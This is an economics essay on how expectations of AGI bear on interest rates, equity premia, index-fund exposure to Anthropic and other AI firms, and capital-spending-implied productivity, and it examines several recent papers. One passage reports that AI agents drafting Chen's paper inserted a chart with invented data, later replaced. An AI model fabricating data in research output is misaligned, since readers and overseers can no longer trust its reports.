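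Chow and colleagues make a mistake about this last reason. They write that faster growth lowers share prices if ψ is greater than one, but the pricing formula shows that prices fall if ψ is less than one. The November 2023 paper contains the same error, although one of its examples is consistent with the formula. In that example, they use the mortgage estimate of 0.1 for ψ and correctly conclude that news of faster growth would make share prices fall strongly. They also cite the economist John Cochrane, who thinks that growth does lower share prices in reality. That view requires a low ψ, but the cross-country regressions, taken at face value, suggest a high one.

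The argument about interest rates applies to the level of the whole market. It matters much less when comparing one group of shares with another, because higher rates affect all of them. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster mentioned by Chow and colleagues, has argued for watching the share prices of chip makers. Most of the important ones are listed, and private rivals would struggle to replace them. They also sell to every AI developer, so they could profit from a boom whichever developer won. If their shares rose much faster than the rest of the market, investors would probably be expecting heavy demand for AI.

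This answers the objection about private companies better than it answers the others. Chip makers could still lose their profits to governments or competitors, and extinction would make their shares worthless too. A higher discount rate also hurts companies more the later their profits arrive. When the rate rises from 8 to 24 percent, a dollar of profit due next year loses 13 percent of its present value, while a dollar due in ten years loses 75 percent. A chip maker with large profits today would therefore lose less of its value than an AI developer whose profits were all in the future, even if investors expected both to succeed.

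Another reader of the essay pointed out that there is no price for Nvidia in a world without AGI. Investors could see that the company was worth about $400 billion at the time, but not how much of that depended on an AI boom. Barnett's approach can therefore show that investors have become more optimistic about AI hardware, but not whether they expect AGI or merely several good years for data centres. It is also of little use for estimating the return on a diversified portfolio, where a gain for chip makers may come with losses elsewhere.

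### If only some people can own the machines

The Ramsey rule assumes that everyone shares in the boom. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, drops that assumption in a 2026 paper. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, AI that can automate most human labour raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year in the main version of the model, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe bonds, grows from 6 to more than 20 percent. Bond yields at every maturity fall slightly, even if firms adopt AI very quickly.

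The model has two kinds of people. Owners invest in risky capital and receive most of the gains. Workers depend on their wages and can buy only safe assets. When workers see that machines will take over their jobs, they expect to be poorer, however fast the economy is growing. They therefore save more, "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power" (the paper, quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*). Those savings go into safe assets and push the safe rate down.

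The Ramsey rule still holds for the workers. If the people who set the price of safe bonds expect their consumption to shrink by 1 percent a year, then with ρ at 1 percent and ψ at 1, the safe rate is zero, however fast the whole economy grows.

The return on capital is high because AI makes machines much more productive. Workers would like to earn that return but cannot invest in capital. Owners could profit greatly by borrowing from workers at nearly zero interest and buying more machines, so the gap between the return on capital and the interest rate can last only if borrowing limits or the riskiness of capital hold them back. A premium of more than 20 percent is therefore partly a reward for risk and partly a result of many people being unable to invest.

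Investors discount dividends at the safe rate plus the equity premium, so a low safe rate would not necessarily make shares expensive. In this model, the sum is more than 20 percent. With dividends growing at 11 percent, the price-dividend ratio would be at most about 11. If the discount rate had previously been 8 percent and dividend growth 2 percent, the ratio would have started at 16.7 and fallen by at least a third. A 50 percent rise in profits would offset a one-third fall in the ratio, and profits might well rise that much in an economy that was moving income from workers to owners.

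So Maresca's result contradicts Chow and colleagues on bonds but much less on shares. A saver with money in a bank would earn almost nothing, but a shareholder would earn more than 20 percent a year, which is close to the return in the top row of the first table and well above the economy's growth rate.

The division between owners and workers is too sharp to describe a rich country today. Many workers hold shares through pension funds and could buy more if they expected to lose their jobs. That would narrow the gap by pushing up share prices and leaving less money for safe bonds. But many people have no savings to invest, and those who fear unemployment may not want to put their savings into shares, which can fall by half. The division is a more reasonable assumption if the best investments are in private AI companies that the public cannot buy. In Chen's hedging model, households shut out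 of these investments buy listed AI stocks as a partial substitute, which raises their price.

Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), has the opposite result for interest rates. It models households that can invest and that expect AI to do most of the work one day. Each household tries to own as much as possible before then, because wealth will determine who receives the income from AI. Households accept a low return on capital today in exchange for a larger claim later, so borrowers have to offer much higher interest to attract their money. In the model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent before any breakthrough occurs. Blockworks quotes Maresca as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

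In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), MIT economist Ricardo Caballero describes an economy in which interest rates could rise first and fall later. Optimism about AI raises share prices, which encourages firms to invest. Interest rates rise during the boom because the owners of capital have to put off consumption to fund the investment. If the optimism lasts long enough, the economy settles in a new state with more capital, higher wages and lower interest rates. As Andrews and Farboodi explain, the gains go mainly to rich households, which save a larger part of their wealth, and those savings help to keep interest rates low and share prices high.

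In Caballero's model, the effect of a loss of confidence depends on when it happens. If it happens early, the economy returns to where it started. If it happens after firms have built enough capital, share prices fall and shareholders who bought at the top lose money, but the capital remains and workers continue to benefit from it.

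## Could a diversified portfolio be left behind by the owners of AI?

An investor's portfolio can double in value while the owners of AI companies get rich much faster, leaving the investor far behind. An index fund protects against this only to the extent that it owns those companies. In late 2026, index funds own very little of Anthropic directly, but they own much more of it through Amazon and Google.

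### How soon AI companies could overtake everything else

Suppose AI companies make up 5 percent of the world's wealth and grow by 60 percent a year, while everything else grows by 10 percent. The rest starts out 19 times as large, but AI companies gain on it by a factor of 1.6 ÷ 1.1 each year, so they draw level after

**ln 19 ÷ ln(1.6 ÷ 1.1) = 7.9 years**

By then, a portfolio without AI companies is worth 2.1 times what it was at the start. But total wealth has quadrupled, so the share outside AI has fallen from 95 to 50 percent.

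The investor can buy twice as much food, furniture or travel as before, but holds a smaller share of total wealth. That smaller share matters for things in fixed supply, such as land in a city centre. If the price of that land rises in line with total wealth, it quadruples, and the portfolio buys only about half as much land as before.

An investor who starts with 5 percent of their portfolio in AI companies and leaves it alone ends up with four times as much money and the same share of world wealth. If the investor starts with only 1 percent in AI companies, the portfolio grows to 2.5 times its original value, and the investor's share of world wealth falls by 38 percent.

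The outcome depends heavily on how fast AI companies grow. In this table everything else still grows by 10 percent a year:

| Growth of AI companies a year | Years until they draw level | Portfolio without AI companies by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34 | 25 times its original value |
| 30% | 18 | 5.4 times |
| 60% | 7.9 | 2.1 times |
| 100% | 4.9 | 1.6 times |

Growth of 60 percent a year for eight years is a demanding assumption. AI companies would become 40 times as valuable and total wealth would grow by 19 percent a year, so either output would have to grow about that fast or wealth would become much larger relative to output. Suppose total wealth stays at five years' output and investors pay 25 times yearly profit for AI companies. To be worth half of all wealth, those companies would need profits equal to 10 percent of world output. In good years, all US corporations together have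 earned about that share of US output.

Such growth does happen over short periods. Anthropic raised money from private investors in May at a valuation of $965 billion, and its listing in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion (Anthropic, 2026). But some of that increase was new money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the shares it sold. The total value of AI companies can therefore grow faster than the wealth of people who already own them.

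### How much of Anthropic an index fund owns

Most indexes weight a company by its free float. If a company is worth $1 trillion but the public can trade only 8 percent of its shares, the index weights it as an $80 billion company. Otherwise, index funds would try to buy shares that founders and early investors did not intend to sell.

Before the listing, Vanguard expected the public to be able to trade 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic (*Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight*, 2026). The public bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The holdings that Lichtenberg (2026) gives for Amazon and Google in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* imply a total of about 13.3 billion shares, so the public bought roughly 8 percent, somewhat more than Vanguard expected. The $1.5 trillion valuation implies about 18 billion shares, presumably because it includes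 stock options and notes that could later become shares. On that count, the public bought about 6 percent.

Vanguard estimated that Anthropic would initially make up 0.05 to 0.15 percent of its total US market fund, or $5 to $15 of every $10,000. Anthropic's weight would be about 12 times as large if the index counted all of its shares.

But the fund also owns Amazon, which holds 14.6 percent of Anthropic, and Google's parent company, whose stake is 13.4 percent. Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and a subsidiary of the chip maker TSMC bought smaller amounts alongside the public sale. Altogether, listed companies own at least 29 percent of Anthropic. Adding the 8 percent that the public bought directly gives about 37 percent. A fund that holds all listed companies therefore gets more than a third of the exposure to Anthropic that it would have if every share were free to trade. (The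 true figure is slightly lower, because founders and other insiders own part of Amazon and Google.)

These indirect holdings also gave index investors a share of the growth before the listing. Lichtenberg calculates that Amazon and Google put about $51 billion into Anthropic and had gained roughly $260 billion at the listing price. Amazon could raise its stake to 23.6 percent by converting all the notes it holds.

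Owning a share of Anthropic's profits does not give an investor a matching say in how the company is run. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Amazon, Google and the other business partners hold shares with full economic rights but no general vote. The founders hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the general vote and no claim on profits. Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit, so it may sometimes choose to earn less than it could.

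Even so, an index fund might hold more AI than it needs to keep up with world wealth, because much of that wealth is in houses, land and private businesses with no stake in AI. Suppose publicly traded shares make up a quarter of world wealth, AI companies make up 5 percent of it, and the public owns 37 percent of those companies, directly or through other listed firms. AI would then make up 7.4 percent of the fund, compared with 5 percent of world wealth. The fund's owner would gain on the average holder of wealth, although AI founders would still pull ahead. Someone with only a house and a bank account would fall behind both the fund's owner and the founders.

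### When index funds buy

Each index provider has its own rules for adding a large new company.

| Index | Rule for a large new listing | Anthropic's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Morningstar US total market, FTSE Global All Cap | After about 5 trading days | Due about 25 November |
| MSCI | After about 10 trading days | Due about 3 December |
| Russell 1000 | After about 5 trading days, or at a scheduled review close by | Expected 11 December |
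| Nasdaq-100 | After 15 trading days for the largest companies | 21 December |
| S&P 500 | After at least 12 months, and only with profits | Late 2027 at the earliest |

To join the S&P 500, a company must have positive earnings in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). People who own only an S&P 500 fund will therefore have a stake in Anthropic only through Amazon, Google and its other listed shareholders for at least a year. Vanguard's fund of US companies outside the S&P 500 holds correspondingly more Anthropic stock, an estimated 0.65 to 1.3 percent.

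A few days can greatly change the price a fund pays. Anthropic's shares rose from a close below $83 on 25 November to a close of $121.04 on 3 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Funds with a five-day rule bought near the start of that rise, while funds that track the Nasdaq-100 had to wait. If the shares had kept falling, waiting would have saved the Nasdaq-100 funds money.

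Index providers changed their rules in 2026 to add new companies faster, ahead of several very large listings. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, joined the Russell 1000 about a week after its June listing and the Nasdaq-100 in less than a month. Anthropic took longer mainly because it listed shortly before the regular December reviews.

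Critics of the faster rules worry that index funds will have to buy at inflated prices. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the funds to force-fed geese and cites a JPMorgan estimate that those tracking the Nasdaq-100 will buy more than $12 billion of Anthropic shares. Traders who know when the funds must buy can buy first and sell to them at a higher price. But the cost to a total-market investor is tiny. If Anthropic makes up 0.15 percent of the fund and the fund pays 20 percent too much, the investor loses $3 for every $10,000 invested. Missing a fortyfold gain on the same holding would cost about $585.

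The slower problem is that the free float grows only as insiders sell. If Anthropic's shares triple before founders and employees sell theirs, index funds will pay three times as much for those shares, and the sellers will keep the gain.

OpenAI is the most important AI developer still outside the stock market. PitchBook (2026), a provider of data on private companies, reports that OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing, and Parekh expects it to follow Anthropic into the indexes. Microsoft's shareholders already own part of OpenAI indirectly. So ordinary investors are gaining access to the leading AI companies, but only once those companies are enormous.

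### Companies that do not exist yet

Investors can't buy shares in a company that hasn't been founded. The economists Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas built a theory of displacement risk on this fact in 2012, and Chen adapts the theory to AI. In their model, new companies keep taking business from old ones, and much of the income goes to innovators who previously owned no part of the market.

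Suppose total consumption grows by 3 percent in an ordinary year, and newcomers end the year with 2 percent of the total. Everyone else's consumption grows by about 1 percent. In a year of rapid innovation, total consumption might grow by 6 percent while newcomers end up with 8 percent of the total. Everyone else, including existing investors, would then consume about 2.5 percent less than the year before, even though the economy grew faster.

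Diversification cannot remove this risk, because newcomers threaten nearly all existing companies at once. Greenwood and Jovanovic used a similar threat to explain the fall in share prices in the 1970s. Growth stocks, which are shares in existing companies that benefit from innovation, are the closest thing to insurance. They do well in the years when their owners are otherwise falling behind, so investors accept a lower average return on them.

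Chen replaces this steady displacement with a sudden leap in AI that has a small chance of happening each year. The leap raises total consumption by 50 percent but cuts the typical household's by 25 percent. Listed AI companies pay 15 percent of all dividends before the leap and 32 percent afterwards. Their dividends more than triple, while those of other listed companies rise by only 20 percent. Because the household is poorer after the leap, an extra dollar is about three times as valuable to it as before, given the risk aversion that Chen assumes. Households therefore pay a high price today for AI shares, which would pay much more after the leap.

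| Yearly chance of the leap | Price-dividend ratio, AI shares | Price-dividend ratio, other shares | AI shares relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 times |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 times |

If one leap in five killed everyone, the last ratio would fall from 2.0 to 1.7, because insurance is no use to the dead.

Holding AI shares as insurance against the leap is expensive. If the leap has a 1 percent chance of happening, AI shares return about 5.8 percent in a year without it, compared with 9.7 percent for other shares. Investors who hold AI shares instead of other shares therefore give up nearly four percentage points in each such year.

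An owner of the whole stock market benefits from Chen's leap because total dividends rise by 50 percent, in line with the economy. The household ends up poorer mainly because it loses income from work. The model therefore gives people who live on wages more reason to worry than people who live on an index fund. It also treats the household's loss as fixed, no matter how many AI shares the household owns, so it can be used to price AI shares as insurance but not to work out how many to buy.

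An early draft by the AI agents that wrote most of the paper contained a chart with invented data, which they later replaced. Chen also says that Proposition 3 is incorrect as written. Under the proposition, households that cannot buy private AI stakes may prefer to block AI even when it would make the economy richer. According to Chen, this holds only if the model leaves out extinction risk. The prices in the table do not depend on the proposition.

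There is little direct evidence that investors buy AI shares as insurance. Chen notes that the NASDAQ has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but technology companies' profits also grew quickly. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measured which companies' share prices tended to rise when people used more AI. From January 2024 to April 2026, the most exposed fifth of companies outperformed the least exposed fifth by 0.6 percentage points a week, or roughly 37 percent a year.

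This may not contradict the theory. Insurance should earn less than other investments, but it would earn a great deal while people were coming to think they needed it. In Chen's table, raising the yearly chance from 0.1 to 1 percent makes AI shares 155 percent more expensive. Borri and colleagues accept that changing expectations may explain their result, and two years of data cannot distinguish a lasting premium from a run of unexpected good news.

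Governments could provide insurance that markets do not. Chen considers a leap that multiplies output by ten but cuts the household's share to a twentieth of its former level, which halves the household's consumption. If the government taxed AI owners at 30 percent, the household would consume 3.5 times as much as before the leap, even if more than a quarter of the revenue were wasted.

### Competing to own more of AI

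Households might also respond by saving more, as they do in Maresca's 2025 model, where a household's wealth determines how much AI labour it will control. A parameter, λ, sets how much wealth matters. A household with twice as much capital as another receives twice as much AI labour when λ is 1, four times as much when λ is 2, and 16 times as much when λ is 4.

In the model, the total amount of AI labour is fixed, so a household can gain a larger share only at the expense of others. Households initially save around 80 percent of the economy's output to try to increase their shares. But they all start with the same wealth and make the same choices, so they give up consumption and nobody's share rises. Maresca acknowledges that the saving rate is extreme, and suggests that borrowing limits or different beliefs about AI would bring it down.

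Because the households are identical, the model does not show what happens to a small investor, but its formula suggests that at λ = 2, a household with a tenth of another's wealth receives a hundredth as much AI labour, even if both hold the same index fund. Maresca thinks λ could well be above one, but does not estimate it. Ordinary shares correspond to a λ of exactly one, since every share of the same kind pays the same dividend. For λ to be higher, the rich would need a further advantage, such as access to private deals or political influence.

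In their December 2025 essay "Capital in the 22nd Century", Trammell and Patel expect inequality to grow once machines no longer need workers, partly because wealthy people can invest in fast-growing private companies that the public cannot reach. Even a small advantage in annual returns compounds into a large difference over long periods. An investor who earns 12 percent a year for 50 years ends up with about 2.5 times as much as one who earns 10 percent.

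Differences in spending could matter even more. If two people earn the same return on equal fortunes, but one spends 3 percent of their fortune each year and the other spends nothing, the first will own less than a quarter as much as the second after 50 years. Giving everyone access to private companies would not narrow this gap.

Albrecht's reply to the essay separated labour's share from the case for taxing capital, but it leaves open who owns the capital. Even if all income went to capital, inequality would depend on how many people held shares, pensions or a stake in a public fund. The listings of SpaceX and Anthropic, both within a year of the essay, have also weakened the argument about private companies. But private investors had already taken most of the gain by then, which was Trammell and Patel's worry.

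### Why AI companies might not pull ahead

AI companies have to pay for computing power, and many of their suppliers are publicly traded. PitchBook estimates that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44 percent in the second quarter of 2026, so about 56 cents of every dollar of revenue went to the direct costs of providing the service, mostly computing. An index fund that owned no Anthropic shares would still profit from Anthropic's growth through its shares in those suppliers.

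Anthropic has committed to pay suppliers about $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Zinner. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, highlight $417 billion in future leases. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic must spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, even if it does not use the capacity. About $71 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue also came from sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee.

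An AI company's value depends heavily on how revenue is split between it and its suppliers. PitchBook calculates that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation needed a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. With a margin below 35 percent, Anthropic would be worth 70 to 81 percent less. If the margin fell because suppliers charged more, their shareholders would gain much of what Anthropic's shareholders lost. An index fund owns shares in both Anthropic and its suppliers, so it would be far less affected than Anthropic's founders.

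Owning shares in suppliers protects investors much less if AI companies fail. Broadcom sells computing equipment to Anthropic, has offered it financing and bought about $1 billion of its shares. If Anthropic collapsed, Broadcom could lose a customer, a borrower and an investment at the same time.

The companies that use AI could gain more in total than those that make it. Borri and colleagues find that the benefits investors expect from AI reach well beyond technology. Among industries, retail has the most positive exposure to growth in AI use, while health and non-durable goods have the most negative. Companies and industries whose jobs involve a lot of communication, persuasion and teaching have more positive exposure, while those whose jobs involve a lot of analysis have less positive exposure. These findings relate share prices to AI use and do not measure profit, but they do not suggest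 that investors expect a few laboratories to capture all the gains.

Competition would spread the gains further. If the price of a given level of AI ability kept falling by about 97 percent a year, an AI company would have to keep releasing better models just to maintain its revenue, and 60 percent growth would be very hard to sustain for eight years. The benefits would go to customers, many of whom are also index investors.

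All of this assumes that no company gets far ahead of its rivals, but AI developers are trying to do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. The first company to succeed could charge high prices for as long as its lead lasted. It might also design its own chips or compete directly with its customers.

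### One company far ahead, or gains for everyone

Suppose a world has $100 of wealth, of which $25 is in shares that the public can trade. An index investor owns the same small fraction of each company's tradable shares. AI then raises total wealth to $200.

| Who receives the gain | Publicly held shares afterwards | Growth of the index fund | Part of world wealth (25% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
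| One AI company, 37% publicly owned, like Anthropic | $62 | 2.5 times | 31% |
| One AI company, 10% publicly owned | $35 | 1.4 times | 18% |
| The same company, which also takes half the value of other listed shares | $24 | 0.95 times | 12% |
| Everyone, in proportion to existing wealth | $50 | 2 times | 25% |
| Everyone, but competition leaves only a tenth for public shareholders | $35 | 1.4 times | 18% |

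For an index investor, who owns the AI companies matters more than how concentrated the gains are. An index fund would do better with a single dominant company than with evenly spread gains, provided the public owned enough of that company. If insiders owned almost all of it and it took business from listed firms, the fund would lose money even as the world became twice as rich.

The fund grows to 1.4 times its value whether one private company dominates or competition is strong, but an index investor should much prefer strong competition. Most of the new wealth then belongs to millions of homeowners, small businesses and savers, and the investor also benefits from cheaper goods. If one company dominates, most of the wealth belongs to a small group, who could also use it to gain political power.

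The recent listings make the outcome in the worst row less likely than it was at the start of 2026. Google, SpaceX and Anthropic are publicly traded, and OpenAI has taken the first step toward listing. But the company that pulls ahead might not exist yet. It might also prefer to stay private, since owners who expected their company to overtake the rest of the world would have little reason to share ownership. They would sell shares only if they needed money, as Anthropic did to pay for computing power.

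## What do investment, bond yields and share prices in 2026 imply?

The largest technology companies are investing in 2026 as if AI had already greatly raised productivity. US share prices are high enough to imply a lot of future growth, but they would also be this high if investors had become willing to accept lower returns. Long-term bond yields show little sign that investors expect a boom soon. A diversified portfolio's return from AGI would depend partly on how much of the resulting growth is already included in share prices.

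### Share prices and real yields

The S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, closed at 7,297 on 4 December, according to Yardeni's *US MARKET CALL* (2026). The index had fallen after the November elections, and worries about AI deepened the fall before the index regained 5.6 percent. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) put the index at 7,404 on 1 December and reported that traders saw a nearly 90 percent chance that US interest rates would rise the following week.

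The dividend yield is a better guide to whether shares are expensive. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 cost about 94 times its yearly dividends in May 2026, a yield of 1.06 percent. The dividend yield on US shares in the 20th century was about 4.5 percent. Part of the difference comes from share buybacks, which the dividend yield leaves out. In May 2026, a 30-year inflation-protected US government bond yielded 2.7 percent.

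If the price-dividend ratio stays constant, shareholders earn the dividend yield plus the growth in dividends per share. With growth of 2 percent, that comes to about 3.1 percent a year, only 0.4 points more than the safe bond. Investors must therefore expect faster growth or accept a very small equity premium. The table shows how much growth they need for a given premium:

| Equity premium | Real return required | Growth needed in dividends per share |
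|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| 3% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 6.6% |

If dividends per share grew 6.6 percent a year, they would be almost seven times as large in 30 years, while an economy growing 2 percent a year would not double. Buybacks can explain some of the difference. If companies retire 1.5 percent of their shares each year, dividends per share grow 1.5 percentage points faster than total dividends.

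Caballero notes that stock market value has become concentrated in AI-related companies, so a broad index also depends heavily on AI. Bloom (2026) points out in *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* that the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies have greatly outperformed the rest of the S&P 500. If companies that rely on AI spending made up 40 percent of an index, and their shares fell by 30 percent while all others held steady, the index would lose 12 percent.

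### What companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter start from the capital spending of five companies: Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capital spending | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

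The 2026 total comes from the companies' own forecasts, except for Microsoft's part, which comes from analysts. Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 total themselves, partly from contracts the companies had already signed. The percentages are approximate because the companies also build outside the United States. Even so, the 2026 figure is far above the 1.5 percent of GDP that telecoms investment reached in the late 1990s. By November, forecasts for the biggest builders were about $800 billion for 2026 and at least $1 trillion for 2027, according to Ma (2026) in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*.

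Managers would not spend this much unless they expected to earn it back, Wachter and Wachter argue, so the spending reveals how productive they think AI has become. In their model, if AI becomes x times as productive, companies want x times as much AI capital. They assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies owned $620 billion of it. Their spending from 2024 to 2027, $2,452 billion in total, has to pay for one year's replacement of the old equipment, the expansion to x times as much, and three years' replacement of the larger amount:

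**2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (x − 1) + 0.75x)**

The solution is x = 2.7. The return investors require does not affect the answer because it is the same before and after the expansion.

Other assumptions would change the result. The 2022 spending included warehouses and offices. If only half of it was for AI, and non-AI spending has stayed constant since, the same calculation gives 4.4 instead of 2.7. But some of the recent spending may be for future advances, which would make the leap so far smaller.

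Wachter and Wachter then suppose that AI productivity could jump by the same factor again. They assume a 50 percent chance of a jump in 2029 and another 50 percent chance in 2030, which gives three scenarios:

| | Moderate | Transformative | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further jumps by 2030 | None | One | Two |
| Probability | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| GDP added by 2030 | 5.4% | 19.7% | 58.2% |
| Extra growth a year, over seven years | 0.8 points | 2.6 points | 6.8 points |
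| AI's share of output | 8.0% | 19.0% | 38.7% |
| AI investment a year afterwards | $441 billion | $1,186 billion | $3,192 billion |

(The growth rates in the table are compounded. The paper divides the total gain by seven, which gives 8.3 points for the singularity scenario. Its introduction also puts that scenario's GDP gain at about 40 percent, but the abstract and the results say 58.)

In the singularity scenario, growth stays slightly below 10 percent even with ordinary growth added, because AI starts at only about 3 percent of output. The probability-weighted average gain across the scenarios is 26 percent, but only the first 5 percent comes from the spending data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent chance of each further jump, rather than estimating it, because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty.

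In the moderate scenario, AI investment settles at $441 billion a year, 60 percent below the estimate for 2027. The productivity surge justifies the earlier spending, but companies have built what they need and only replace it. Chip makers would lose a large part of their sales even though AI has succeeded.

The calculation does not imply a windfall for shareholders either. It assumes that the last dollar invested earns just the required return, which Wachter and Wachter set at 15 percent a year after inflation. Their May 2026 slides give enough figures to check this for the moderate scenario, in which GDP is 5 percent higher. AI capital earns about $240 billion a year after replacement costs, up from $85 billion before the boom. But its owners have added more than $1.1 trillion of capital, so the extra income is about 13.5 percent a year of what they put in, close to the required return.

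### The chance of more booms after 2030

For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter infer the chance of another jump from share prices. They assume an equity premium of 5 percent, round the required return up to 8 percent and conclude that investors expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. In their model, the AI sector's average growth equals the yearly chance of a jump times the gain from it:

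**chance × (2.7 − 1) = 7%**

The chance of a jump is therefore about 4 percent a year, which leaves a 44 percent chance of no jump between 2030 and 2050. Starting from the moderate scenario, AI adds 30 percent to GDP by 2050 on average, with an 80 percent range of 5 to 58 percent. Starting from the singularity scenario, it adds 231 percent, with a range of 58 to 440 percent.

Wachter and Wachter call the 4 percent figure a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it is sensitive to its assumptions. With an equity premium of 3 percent, the same method gives 2.7 percent a year. If 2 percentage points of the dividend growth would have happened without AI, the figure drops to 1.6 percent. The method also treats dividend growth across the whole S&P 500 as growth of the AI sector.

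The possibility of booms would also change the return that investors require. The next table uses a risk aversion of 3, a moderate dislike of uncertainty, and sets the elasticity of intertemporal substitution at one:

| Size of the AI sector | Safe real rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| No AI booms possible | 3.63% | 0.39% |
| As in the moderate scenario | 3.81% | 0.42% |
| As in the transformative scenario | 4.00% | 0.55% |
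| As in the singularity scenario | 4.18% | 1.00% |
| The whole economy | 4.16% | 3.53% |

The premium rises because shares pay best in a boom, when people are already rich and an extra dollar is worth less to them. Wachter and Wachter report an increase of about 3 points in their abstract, but only once AI makes up nearly the whole economy. If AI stayed at its size in the singularity scenario, the increase would be 0.6 points. The price-dividend ratio is the same in every row because the elasticity is one.

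The table also weakens the 4 percent estimate. The model prices a claim on all consumption, which is safer than shares, so a lower premium is reasonable. But without AI, the model produces a premium of only 0.4 percent, which does not support the 5 percent premium that Wachter and Wachter needed to infer the chance of a boom.

### Are the companies overinvesting?

Any inference from the spending depends on managers being right about AI. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be overoptimistic, as they were about fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Competing companies can also overinvest even if they are right about the technology. If several companies each expect to win most of the same market, together they will build more than it needs.

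To test this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied gain in productivity is 2.0 times for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They conclude that the implied gain is large even when each company is considered separately.

The objection still stands, because a company's spending looks the same whether it expects AI to improve or expects to take its rivals' customers. If five companies of equal size each expected to take over the whole market, each might build five times its current capacity even if none of them expected AI to improve.

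Revenue is a better test. In the model, the five companies own about $1.7 trillion of AI capital by 2027. That capital has to earn about $670 billion a year after running costs to cover 25 percent depreciation and a 15 percent return. Ma reports that Vicky Redwood of the research firm Capital Economics calculated that AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify the planned spending. That is growth of 78 percent a year over four years. Redwood thinks this is possible, but only if AI displaces existing businesses and workers much faster than it has so far.

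Some of the demand also comes from companies that the builders and their suppliers finance. Bloom's slides show Nvidia investing $100 billion in OpenAI while OpenAI pays $100 billion for Nvidia's chips, which raises Nvidia's profits and OpenAI's valuation. Wachter and Wachter's estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending relies partly on contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic. These contracts are real commitments but weaker evidence of demand than payments from companies that earn their money elsewhere.

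Productivity data are not yet conclusive. A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study of nearly 490,000 company earnings calls found no measurable effect of AI on national productivity (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026). One of the bank's economists suggested that the statistics might be missing real gains. In a survey of executives, Baslandze and coauthors found that companies reported larger gains than their accounts showed, probably because the extra revenue takes time to arrive. This is plausible, but executives who had overestimated AI would give the same answers.

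The companies could also be investing too little, because managers are cautious or are restricting capacity to keep prices high. AI's true productivity gain would then exceed 2.7. But overinvestment seems the greater danger, because the companies are racing each other and have yet to earn the revenue they need. Although their spending is good evidence of what they believe about AI, it is much weaker evidence that those beliefs are correct.

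### Bond yields when new models come out

Government bonds provide a separate test, because their payments do not depend on AI companies' profits. Andrews and Farboodi examined US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured changes from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it. Starting early matters because outside experts sometimes get access before the public. They used a regression to separate the effects of releases that came close together.

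Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. That is a large move for such a big market, since a 0.1-point fall raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years by 3 percent. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot fully explain the drop.

To check whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. With a window of 15 trading days on each side, and after adjusting for the number of bonds tested, chance alone would produce a result this strong about 4 percent of the time. With the full 30-day window, the figure was 13 percent.

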